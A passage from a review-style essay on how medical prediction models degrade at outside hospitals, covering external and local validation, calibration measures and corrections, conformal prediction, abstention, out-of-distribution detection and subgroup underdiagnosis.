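These numbers can't be used to estimate how often a hospital that buys a model will have problems with it, because the researchers chose the conditions. A ninety-nine-fold difference in prevalence between hospitals is far larger than the natural difference between Mount Sinai and NIH, which was already extreme. The COVID-19 datasets were close to the worst possible case, and nobody would choose to assemble data that way. Image-damage benchmarks often increase the damage until models fail. Even in the pneumonia study,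 performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons, and the Henry Ford model's performance barely changed.

They may not be an upper limit either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) observes that most evaluations use clean, uniform, well-labelled datasets, which leave out much of the noise and variety of clinical work. A hospital's scanners, patients and record-keeping can all change in the same year, while an experiment usually changes one thing. Finding the rate requires testing real models on patients from many hospitals. Even a model that passes those tests may be relying on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital.

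## Tests on patient data from other hospitals

Most external validation studies run a finished model on stored records or images from another hospital, so they cost little by the standards of medical research and put no patient at risk. They are also the main source of figures on how much worse models perform at a new hospital.

### How a study is done

In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function. Their study is a good example of the steps involved.

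Lee and colleagues built their models at a hospital in Goyang, South Korea, and held back a tenth of its 83,085 admissions for the internal test. They ran the external tests on 68,615 admissions to a hospital in Chuncheon, also in South Korea, and 5,623 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from Boston.

Next, researchers choose which patients to include in the test, ideally everyone the model would be used on. Lee and colleagues needed several days of data from before each kidney injury, so they included patients with kidney injury only if they had stayed at least 96 hours, and other patients if they had stayed at least 24. This excluded the many intensive-care patients who develop kidney injury soon after they arrive. Only 4.9% of the remaining Boston patients had kidney injury, although it affects more than half of intensive-care patients in general.

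The researchers then freeze the model and its threshold. Choosing a new threshold on the outside data would use diagnoses that a hospital doesn't yet have when it starts using the model. Lee and colleagues kept the thresholds from Goyang, but Zech and colleagues reset theirs at each site. The researchers must also decide what the model does when an input is missing. For example, the Boston hospital did not routinely record three of the 51 inputs.

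These tests also need a reference standard, the method for deciding what each patient really had. It should be the same at every site; otherwise a difference in labelling looks like an error by the model. Kidney injury has an international definition based largely on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Imaging studies often have to use a weaker standard. In a review in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) found that 355 of 535 deep learning studies used the radiologist's report as the reference standard and only 46 used pathology.

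Finally, the researchers compare the external result with the internal one, using the same measures and giving a confidence interval for each.

### One study, three hospitals

Lee and colleagues trained each type of model to predict kidney injury 0, 48 and 72 hours before the patient met the definition of it. The table gives the AUROC for three of the five types. The masked CNN and the ITE-Transformer are neural networks that process a patient's measurements as a sequence. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and is not deep learning.

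| Model | Hours ahead | Goyang (home) | Chuncheon | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked CNN | 0 | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| Masked CNN | 48 | 0.950 | 0.793 | 0.877 |
| Masked CNN | 72 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| ITE-Transformer | 0 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| ITE-Transformer | 48 | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| ITE-Transformer | 72 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
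| XGBoost | 48 | 0.885 | 0.806 | 0.668 |
| XGBoost | 72 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |

In the home test, the CNN's score is only 0.017 lower when it predicts three days ahead than when it predicts at the moment of diagnosis. In Boston, the difference is 0.315. A study that tested only the 0-hour CNN would have reported complete success if it used only Boston's data, and a large fall if it used only Chuncheon's.

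The home test was also an unreliable guide to which model would do best elsewhere. The CNN had the best home score at every horizon, but the transformer beat it in Chuncheon at every horizon and in Boston at 48 and 72 hours. Lee and colleagues conclude that deep learning substantially outperformed the simpler models on outside data, but the figures they cite are from Boston at 0 hours. In Chuncheon at 72 hours, XGBoost beat all three of the study's deep networks.

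Even the excellent 0-hour scores in Boston need some caution, because at 0 hours a model is recognising kidney injury that has already developed, which is easier and less useful than predicting it. The choice of patients may also have raised the scores. Three quarters of the Boston patients stayed no more than about two and a half days, but every patient with kidney injury had to have stayed at least four. A network could therefore have ranked these patients well from the length of their records alone.

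AUROC also doesn't show how a model performs at its frozen threshold. The 72-hour transformer had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 84% at its home hospital. In Boston its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 7%, because it flagged nearly everyone. Its PPV there was 5.1% in a group where 4.9% had the condition, so an alert was almost useless to doctors, although the AUROC of 0.713 means the scores still ranked patients better than chance.

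Lee and colleagues then simulated continuous monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours. At an alert threshold of 0.5, the CNN flagged over 98% of the patients who never developed kidney injury, while the transformer flagged about 7%.

### What the reviews found

Systematic reviews collect studies like this one and compare their internal and external results. Kelly and colleagues covered deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) covered models that predict deterioration in intensive care. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) covered recent CT and MRI models. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026), the largest of the 2026 reviews here, also included simpler kinds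 of machine learning.

| Review | Studies | Externally validated | Direct comparisons | Change on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 535 | 169 (31%) | 77 | Average fall of 6%; from a 4% gain to a 44% loss |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | 572 | 84 (15%) | 82 | Mean AUROC change −0.037; from +0.140 to −0.391 |
| Suleman and colleagues | 6 | All, by selection | 6 | Median AUROC fall of about 0.03 |
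| Pinto Neto and Pinho | 264 | 20 (7.6%) | 10 | Performance fell in 8 of 10 |

Most models in these fields have no published test on outside data. Such tests are becoming more common, at least in intensive care, where the share of studies with external validation rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. The lack of testing is most striking in the Parkinson's studies, where very few teams checked their results on outside data. The median accuracy in those studies was 95.3%, while specialists diagnose the disease correctly only about 80 to 84% of the time.

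The share of externally validated studies depends heavily on which papers a review counts. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* summarises an earlier radiology review in which only 83 of 6,018 papers (1.4%) used external data. The 6,018 probably include many papers that stricter screening would have removed. Performance fell for 81% of the algorithms in those 83 papers, by at least 0.05 for 49% of them and by at least 0.10 for 24%. Rockenschaub and colleagues found a similar result in a quite different field, where 49.5% of models lost more than 0.05.

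Suleman and colleagues warn that specificity falls most, by up to 24 percentage points. Their warning rests on one study of a model that looks for broken necks on CT scans. The model kept its sensitivity in older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Its developers had picked 50 patients with fractures and 50 without instead of taking patients as they arrived. Three other studies in the review reported specificity on both internal and external data. It was higher on external data in two of them and one point lower in the third. The claim may well be true of some kinds of scan, but six studies are too few to establish it.

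Improvements on internal test data have not reliably carried over to data from other hospitals. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviews models that predict whether treatment before surgery has cleared a tumour. Internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while external AUROCs gradually fell. The review included only 16 external test sets, so the trend is suggestive at most.

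### Why the average says little

Results in these reviews vary widely, so a hospital can't rely on the average loss of 0.037 to predict how its own model will perform. With that loss, a model that scores 0.85 at the hospital where it was developed would score about 0.81 elsewhere, which is still far better than guessing. A loss of 0.391 would bring even a perfect model down to 0.609.

The average loss is modest partly because some models improved, with about 5% of the intensive-care models gaining more than 0.05 at the new hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues also used an averaging method that gives extreme results less weight. Nearly half of the models lost more than 0.05, so the typical loss was probably close to 0.05, somewhat worse than the reported average. The 6% in the radiology review averages across different performance measures and tasks, so it is hard to apply to any particular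 product.

A prediction interval is a better summary for a buyer. It describes where the result in a new setting is likely to fall, whereas a confidence interval describes how uncertain the average is. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a 2026 review of models that diagnose lupus, gives both. Nine studies with external validation had an average sensitivity of 0.90, close to the 0.92 in studies with only internal validation. The 95% confidence interval for the external average ran from 0.77 to 0.96, but the prediction interval ran from 0.32 to 0.99. At the next hospital, a model might detect nearly every patient with lupus or miss two out of three.

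One model can also give very different results at two outside sites. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested nine deep networks that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. All nine scored between about 0.82 and 0.90 on data from the same source as their training data, but their results diverged on two outside datasets. A simpler model in the same study fell from 0.690 on the original source's data to 0.324 on one of the outside datasets, which is worse than guessing.

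### Are the validated models the better ones?

Teams choose whether to test their model elsewhere and whether to publish the result. If teams don't publish disappointing results, the true losses in performance would be larger than those in the reviews. Kelly and colleagues suspect such a bias because scores were high on both internal and external data, and 60 of their 77 comparisons showed a fall of 10% or less. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no obvious publication bias in the intensive-care studies.

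In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of models that detect macular degeneration, an eye disease, nine studies with external validation had an average sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 94%. Five studies without it averaged 90% and 91% respectively, and chance could easily explain the difference. This is mild evidence against the suspicion that studies with external validation report higher accuracy, but it doesn't show how the models in the other five studies would have done at another hospital.

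Another bias makes the losses look too large. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in the internal test. The best score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck, so the chosen algorithm would probably have scored a little lower on new patients from the same hospital too. It is unclear which bias is bigger.

The narrow range of data seems a more serious problem. Of the 84 validated intensive-care studies, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, two public American databases, and 36 used no other data. The review therefore largely describes how models perform when moved between the same few collections of American patients.

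### Similar hospitals and harder patients

A model may do well at an outside hospital only because the patients there resemble those it was trained on. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), using records from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The patients had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, and the models predicted the chance of the cancer returning within five years.

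The researchers trained models on patients at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore who had surgery alone. Only 22% of these patients were free of recurrence after five years. The rates were similar in Rotterdam (25%) and Yokohama (24%), and the predicted risks there differed from the observed ones by less than 10 percentage points on average. In Graz, where 62% were free of recurrence, the average difference was nearly 35 points.

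A team that tested these models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have reported that they worked on two more continents. Across all the pairs of hospitals, the models made worse predictions the more the two groups of patients differed. These were conventional statistical models and decision trees, but the argument does not depend on the type of model. The study also suggests that a buyer can do an easy check by comparing the average outcome of its own patients with that of the training patients. The closer the two averages were, the better the model's predicted risks tended to be.

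The opposite mistake is to blame the model when its AUROC falls only because the new hospital's patients are harder to tell apart. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 5% risk of some complication and half have a 45% risk, and a model estimates each patient's risk correctly. Its AUROC is 0.77. At a second hospital, half the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 30% risk. The model is again correct about every patient, and the complication is just as common overall, but the AUROC is 0.57. It is lower because the second hospital's patients have more similar risks.

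A model can also score higher on patients from another hospital. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one whose AUROC rose from 0.864 at the original clinic to 0.931 at another, possibly because the disease progressed at a different rate in the two groups.

Researchers can try to separate the two causes. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) used data on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. The researchers trained a simple model on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital in turn. In four of the five tests, the model did worse than it had on patients from the training hospitals. The researchers then reweighted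 the outside patients to match the training patients. The gap shrank or vanished at three hospitals, which points to differences in patients, but it persisted at the fourth. Doctors at that hospital reached the heart through the leg artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere, although this may not be why the gap persisted.

When a model does worse at a new hospital because the patients there are different, its developer can fairly say that it works on the patients it was designed for, but the hospital still has to treat the patients it has. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that predictions at all five hospitals were markedly worse for patients unlike those in the training data, and that such patients were a substantial share of the total at three of the hospitals. They suggest adapting the model to these patients where they are common and withholding its predictions for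 them where they are rare.

### Testing at every hospital, repeatedly

If results depend this much on the site, a hospital might do better to ignore other hospitals' results and run its own test. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue for roughly this. They propose that every hospital validate a model on its own patients before using it and then at regular intervals. The hospital would start with its historical records, then run the model silently, without using its output in care, and adjust the model with the data it collects along the way. Software companies already maintain other machine learning systems this way.

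Youssef and colleagues mainly object that passing one or two external tests has become the accepted proof that a model is safe and works everywhere. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and those datasets may look nothing like the data at the hospitals that buy the product. Some models also use information about how a hospital runs, such as when staff order tests. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining. They also note that Epic, whose sepsis model was criticized for its performance at hospitals using it, has said it will tune the model to each hospital.

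Defenders of external validation accept most of the criticism of it. Van Calster and colleagues agree that one test cannot validate a model permanently, but they recommend more external validation, across many places and periods. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that people should judge a model by its accuracy across the range of hospitals that might use it, unless its developers intend it only for the hospitals that built it. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) also want both external validation and robustness tests, to estimate how a model will perform in varied settings.

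Many hospitals are also too small to rely on local tests alone. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 50 patients who have the condition. If prevalence is 1%, it must follow about 5,000 patients, and do so again after each retraining, since a retrained model can behave differently. External studies can also rule out a bad model before hundreds of hospitals each spend months discovering the same fault.

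Youssef and colleagues' case for local validation is strongest on accuracy, which a hospital can establish only with its own data. They claim too much when they say that local validation can also assess whether a model is useful in care, because nobody acts on the output while a model runs silently. Local validation shouldn't replace external studies, which are a sensible way to decide which models deserve a local trial. The hospital should then use the trial to decide whether to switch a model on.

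### Models built by AI agents

Adjusting models locally would be easier if building and retraining them took less expert labour. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, writes and runs code by itself, can now do much of this work. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 15 medical prediction tasks and 12 hours for each attempt. Five of the tasks included a test on patients from another group, hospital or period. The agents mostly built decision-tree models, which suit tables of patient data.

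The two best agents, both based on the coding tool Codex, scored slightly higher on average than simple models with fixed settings. When Zhou and colleagues tested the models on patients from other hospitals, how much of their score the models kept depended mainly on the task. Models predicting death in intensive care kept about 99 to 100% at new hospitals in the same database as the training hospitals. Models predicting sepsis kept only 41 to 63% at a hospital from a different system. The simple models kept 52% there, so using agents neither caused nor prevented the drop.

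The sepsis task also tested how much a little local data helps. With 500 labelled patients from the new hospital, Codex's models kept 67% of their score, compared with 52% without them, and the simple models kept 65%. The local data helped, as Youssef and colleagues expected, but both kinds of model still lost about a third of their score.

The agents' code contained errors that did not show in their scores. Eight of 79 valid submissions on survival tasks mishandled patients whose follow-up had ended early, for instance by counting them as dead, and all eight still beat the simple model. The agents checked performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid attempts. The two best agents also produced probabilities with about three times the calibration error of the simple models. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal of one task, the average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016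 and AUROC barely changed.

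## Whether a model's stated probabilities can be trusted

Many medical decisions depend on a probability. Suppose doctors offer a treatment to patients whose risk of a stroke is at least 10%, because at that level the benefit outweighs the side effects. If a model assigns a 10% risk to a group of patients and only 3% of them have a stroke, doctors who rely on the model will treat many people for whom the side effects outweigh the benefit.

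*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in Britain. On data from 2 million patients, NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, a health service that chose NICE Framingham for its higher AUROC would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 using QRISK2.

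Researchers often don't check whether a model's stated probabilities can be trusted. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that studies of machine learning in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, frequently even when they claim external validation. Marconi and Cabitza searched leading medical informatics journals for terms such as "uncertainty quantification" and found them in only 0.3% of machine learning articles from 2010 to 2023. A keyword search misses papers that use other terms, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

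### Measuring calibration

A calibration plot shows the model's stated risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the condition on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Statisticians summarise the plot by fitting a line to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

actual log-odds = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

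The calibration slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is typical of a model that has fitted noise in its training data. The intercept, which statisticians estimate with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk overall. A precise calibration plot requires a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. If 1% of patients have the condition, a hospital would need about 20,000 patients to find 200 who have it.

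Machine learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by stated probability, measure the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

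| Bin | Patients | Average stated risk | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 5% | 4% | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Middle | 200 | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| High | 100 | 80% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The model overstates the risk by 25 percentage points for the patients whom doctors are most likely to treat. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.052 because there are too few of these patients to affect the average much.

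Binning can also hide errors completely. Suppose a bin contains 100 patients given a 10% risk, of whom 30 are ill, and 100 given a 30% risk, of whom 10 are ill. The average stated risk and the observed frequency are both 20%, so the gap is zero, although the model is off by 20 points for both groups. Narrower bins would expose this, but they contain fewer patients, so chance alone produces gaps. In a bin of ten patients who all have a 50% risk, a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about 12 points on average. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that within one family of networks, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins.

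A model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. A model that gives every patient the average risk has an ECE of about zero but can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). It penalises such a model because it reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

### Overconfidence in neural networks

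A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. The network is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained an old five-layer network and a modern 110-layer one to sort images into 100 categories. The modern network was more accurate but less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, against 0.049 for the old one.

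They attribute this overconfidence to how networks are trained. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. Once a large network gets nearly all of its training images right, it can reduce the penalty further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. It then gives very high probabilities to its wrong answers on new images too. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse, so a developer who chose the most accurate version would have ended up with poor probabilities.

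In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how models perform when the inputs change by applying 16 kinds of distortion to images at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks with different random starting values, performed best on strongly distorted images, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

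Newer networks don't all follow this pattern. Minderer and colleagues found that several designs from around 2020 were accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner's *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that more recent networks are often underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of everyday photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Distorting the photographs improved the newer networks' calibration, because distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence. A hospital shouldn't assume that these two errors will cancel out on its own scans.

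Calibration results on photographs may not apply to medical images. Minderer and colleagues found that some of the best-calibrated networks don't use convolution, the older technique of passing small filters across an image. But on four sets of medical images (X-rays, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans), Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, which don't rely on convolution.

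The model that best ranks patients in a new hospital may not give the best probabilities there. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (2026) compared models that predict a gene mutation in brain tumours from scans. When the test data differed severely from the training data, an image model called BiomedCLIP had a higher AUROC, but TabPFN, which works from a table of tumour measurements, was better calibrated.

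### Language models' stated confidence

A user can ask a language model how certain it is of an answer. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models to state their confidence on 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy), at 0.060, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, with 90.4% of answers correct, but ranked fifth on calibration because it was overconfident.

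Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Chance inflates both figures because each model answered only 100 questions per specialty. With that few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of at least 0.02 on average. Comparing the best and worst of 20 specialties also exaggerates the difference, but probably doesn't explain all of it.

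Models' stated confidence seems to be less reliable on tasks less like an exam. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), the correlation between stated certainty and accuracy was at most 0.124, and models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found overconfidence in models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, although larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. These studies mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

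*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration in fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. Asking the same question several times and using the agreement between answers as the measure of confidence worked better, but it takes more computing. Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), these become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences, as they do with most chatbots.

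### Correcting the probabilities

Developers can correct a finished model's probabilities without retraining it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds z by a single number T, the temperature:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by a number T, which developers choose to best fit a set of labelled cases. For example, a probability of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. With T = 2 this becomes 1.47, and the corrected probability is 81%. Patients stay ranked in the same order of risk, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016.

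Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in prevalence. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever the temperature. If only prevalence has changed (label shift), the right correction multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

When a model built at 30% prevalence is used at 5%, correcting its output means multiplying the odds by (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.70), or about 0.123. An output of 50% has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.123 and the corrected probability is about 11%.

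| Model's output | Correct risk at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 52.5% |

If doctors at the new hospital treat everyone whose uncorrected model output is above 10%, they will treat patients whose actual risk is as low as 1.3%. A patient's actual risk doesn't reach 10% until the model's output reaches 47.5%.

This correction can make predictions worse if something other than prevalence has changed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a conventional statistical model that predicts blocked coronary arteries. In its training data 31% of patients had the disease, and in Innsbruck 44% did. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck (its calibration intercept was −1.04), although the higher prevalence alone would have made it underestimate risk. The correction would have raised every prediction, making the overestimation worse. The model's predictions were also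 too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

Local diagnoses are therefore the safest basis for a correction. Without them, a hospital has to rely on a correction fitted elsewhere, which may not work. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) points out that most research has checked calibration only within a single dataset. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, tested temperatures fitted at one hospital on slides from another. The temperature made calibration at the new hospital worse in 16% of cases when the hospitals shared one definition of the label, and in 61% of cases in the benchmark's original pairs of datasets, where labels did not have a consistent meaning.

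Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse when images are heavily distorted. On the most distorted photographs, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of Hekler and colleagues' networks by 0.034 compared with no correction. Developers also can't assume that the correction that works best on their own data will work best elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on eight medical image-and-text models. For most models that read eye scans, the ranking on familiar data had little or no positive relation to the ranking on outside data.

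### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of one probability, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. That hit rate is called coverage. A hospital that wants 90% coverage could proceed as follows:

1. Take 60 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data.
2. Score each patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so that a high score means a bad prediction.
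3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 55th as the cut-off. (The position is 90% of 61, rounded up.)
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 80% probability of disease gets the answer "ill". A patient with a 60% probability gets "ill or healthy", so the doctor knows the prediction is inconclusive.

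The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 60 patients and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any of 61 positions, and 55 of them are within the cut-off, so coverage is 55 ÷ 61, or 90.2%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its sets will tend to be larger and less informative. However, the guarantee is only an average over all patients. If 10% of patients are ill, a system that answers "healthy" for everyone has 90% coverage and misses every sick patient.

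At a different hospital, exchangeability usually fails. If the model does worse on the new patients, more of their scores exceed the cut-off and coverage drops below 90%.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) describes an extreme case. Eniolade trained five models, none of them neural networks, to detect chronic kidney disease using data from a hospital in Vellore, India, and then tested them on patients from Boston.

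| Measure | Vellore (61 test patients) | Boston (97 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE after correction | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Coverage (target 0.90) | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

The 97 Boston patients come from a 100-patient demonstration set intended for software development and teaching. Of these, 23 (24%) had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% of patients in Vellore. The Boston data lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test and doesn't present it as an estimate of performance in a real clinic.

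Something more basic may also have gone wrong. One model, a logistic regression, gave a single answer for each Boston patient, and its coverage was 23.7%, exactly the share who had the disease. Its ECE was 0.761, almost exactly the share who did not. A model that called everyone ill with near certainty would produce both numbers. The difference in prevalence, which Eniolade names as the most direct cause of the poor calibration, would not by itself have lowered the AUROC from near 1.00 to about 0.5. The AUROC fell that far even though Eniolade had worked out the Boston diagnoses from creatinine, which was also one of the inputs. Perhaps some inputs meant different things in the two datasets. The study shows that coverage can collapse, but a hospital can't use it to predict how far coverage is likely to fall.

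Staff can't calculate coverage until they know the true diagnoses, so a drop in coverage would not immediately show them that a model is outside its valid range, contrary to Eniolade's suggestion. Until then, the logistic regression's output would have falsely reassured them, because it gave a single answer for 100% of patients in Boston, up from 93% in Vellore. Another model, XGBoost, returned an empty set for about half of the Boston patients, which staff would have noticed.

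### Models that abstain or flag unfamiliar patients

A hospital can also have a model abstain when its confidence is low and pass those cases to a doctor. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The hospital sends doctors the 200 least confident results, which include 60 of the errors. The error rate on the remaining 800 scans is 5% instead of 10%. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the 200 scans would contain only about 20 errors, and the error rate on the rest would still be about 10%.

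A hospital doesn't need a well-calibrated model to withhold answers on the least confident fifth of scans. That selection depends only on the order of the confidences, which temperature scaling doesn't change when there are two possible answers. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one, assigning a penalty to each error and each abstention. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty at abstention rates up to 70%. Calibration matters more if the hospital uses a fixed cut-off, such as withholding every answer below 90% confidence, because an overconfident model will then withhold too few. A stricter cut-off catches more errors but also withholds more correct answers, so Boie and colleagues conclude that no single cut-off suits every use.

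Abstaining when a model's confidence is low does not prevent confident errors. In the radiology study, 88.4% of the worst errors came with high confidence, so abstaining on every less confident answer would have prevented fewer than 12% of them.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag patients who don't resemble the training data. A model's confidence is a poor tool for this. When Ovadia and colleagues gave networks trained on handwritten digits images that weren't digits, most methods still produced high-confidence answers. *Trust Issues* (2020) found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in tables of medical data either.

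*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) tested methods for flagging patients unlike those in a model's training data. The methods detected obviously unfamiliar patients but struggled with subtler differences. Flagging can still be worthwhile, because models that assessed intensive-care patients and the risk of falls performed worse on unfamiliar patients.

Many errors involve patients who resemble those in the training data, so a system that flags unfamiliar cases can miss them. A model that relies on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax, the condition they treat, can miss an untreated case on an ordinary-looking X-ray. Disagreement within an ensemble may not reveal the error, because all its networks can rely on the same shortcut. A detector that checks only the images also can't detect a concept shift, in which the correct diagnosis for a given image changes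 but the images don't. A hospital can measure how much a flagging system helps by running it silently, without affecting care, and counting how many of the model's errors it flags and how many correct results it would send to doctors unnecessarily.

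## Performance in subgroups of patients

A model can rank patients well and give accurate probabilities on average, yet do badly for women, for teenagers or for people with an unusual form of a disease. Three causes account for much of this. The training data may contain too few patients from a group, or unrepresentative ones. The label may measure something other than illness, or the disease may have subtypes that nobody labelled. The cause matters because extra data from a group won't help if the labels are wrong.

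*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that 38% of the reported instances of bias concerned which patients were in the data and 19% concerned the labels. These figures measure how often researchers report each cause, not how much harm it does.

### Ill patients whom a model calls healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used 707,626 chest X-rays of 129,819 patients from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and the NIH collection. They trained models on each collection separately and on all three together, and set one threshold for all patients. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of ill patients whom the model classified as healthy. If a hospital used such a model to decide whom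 doctors see first, these patients would be seen last.

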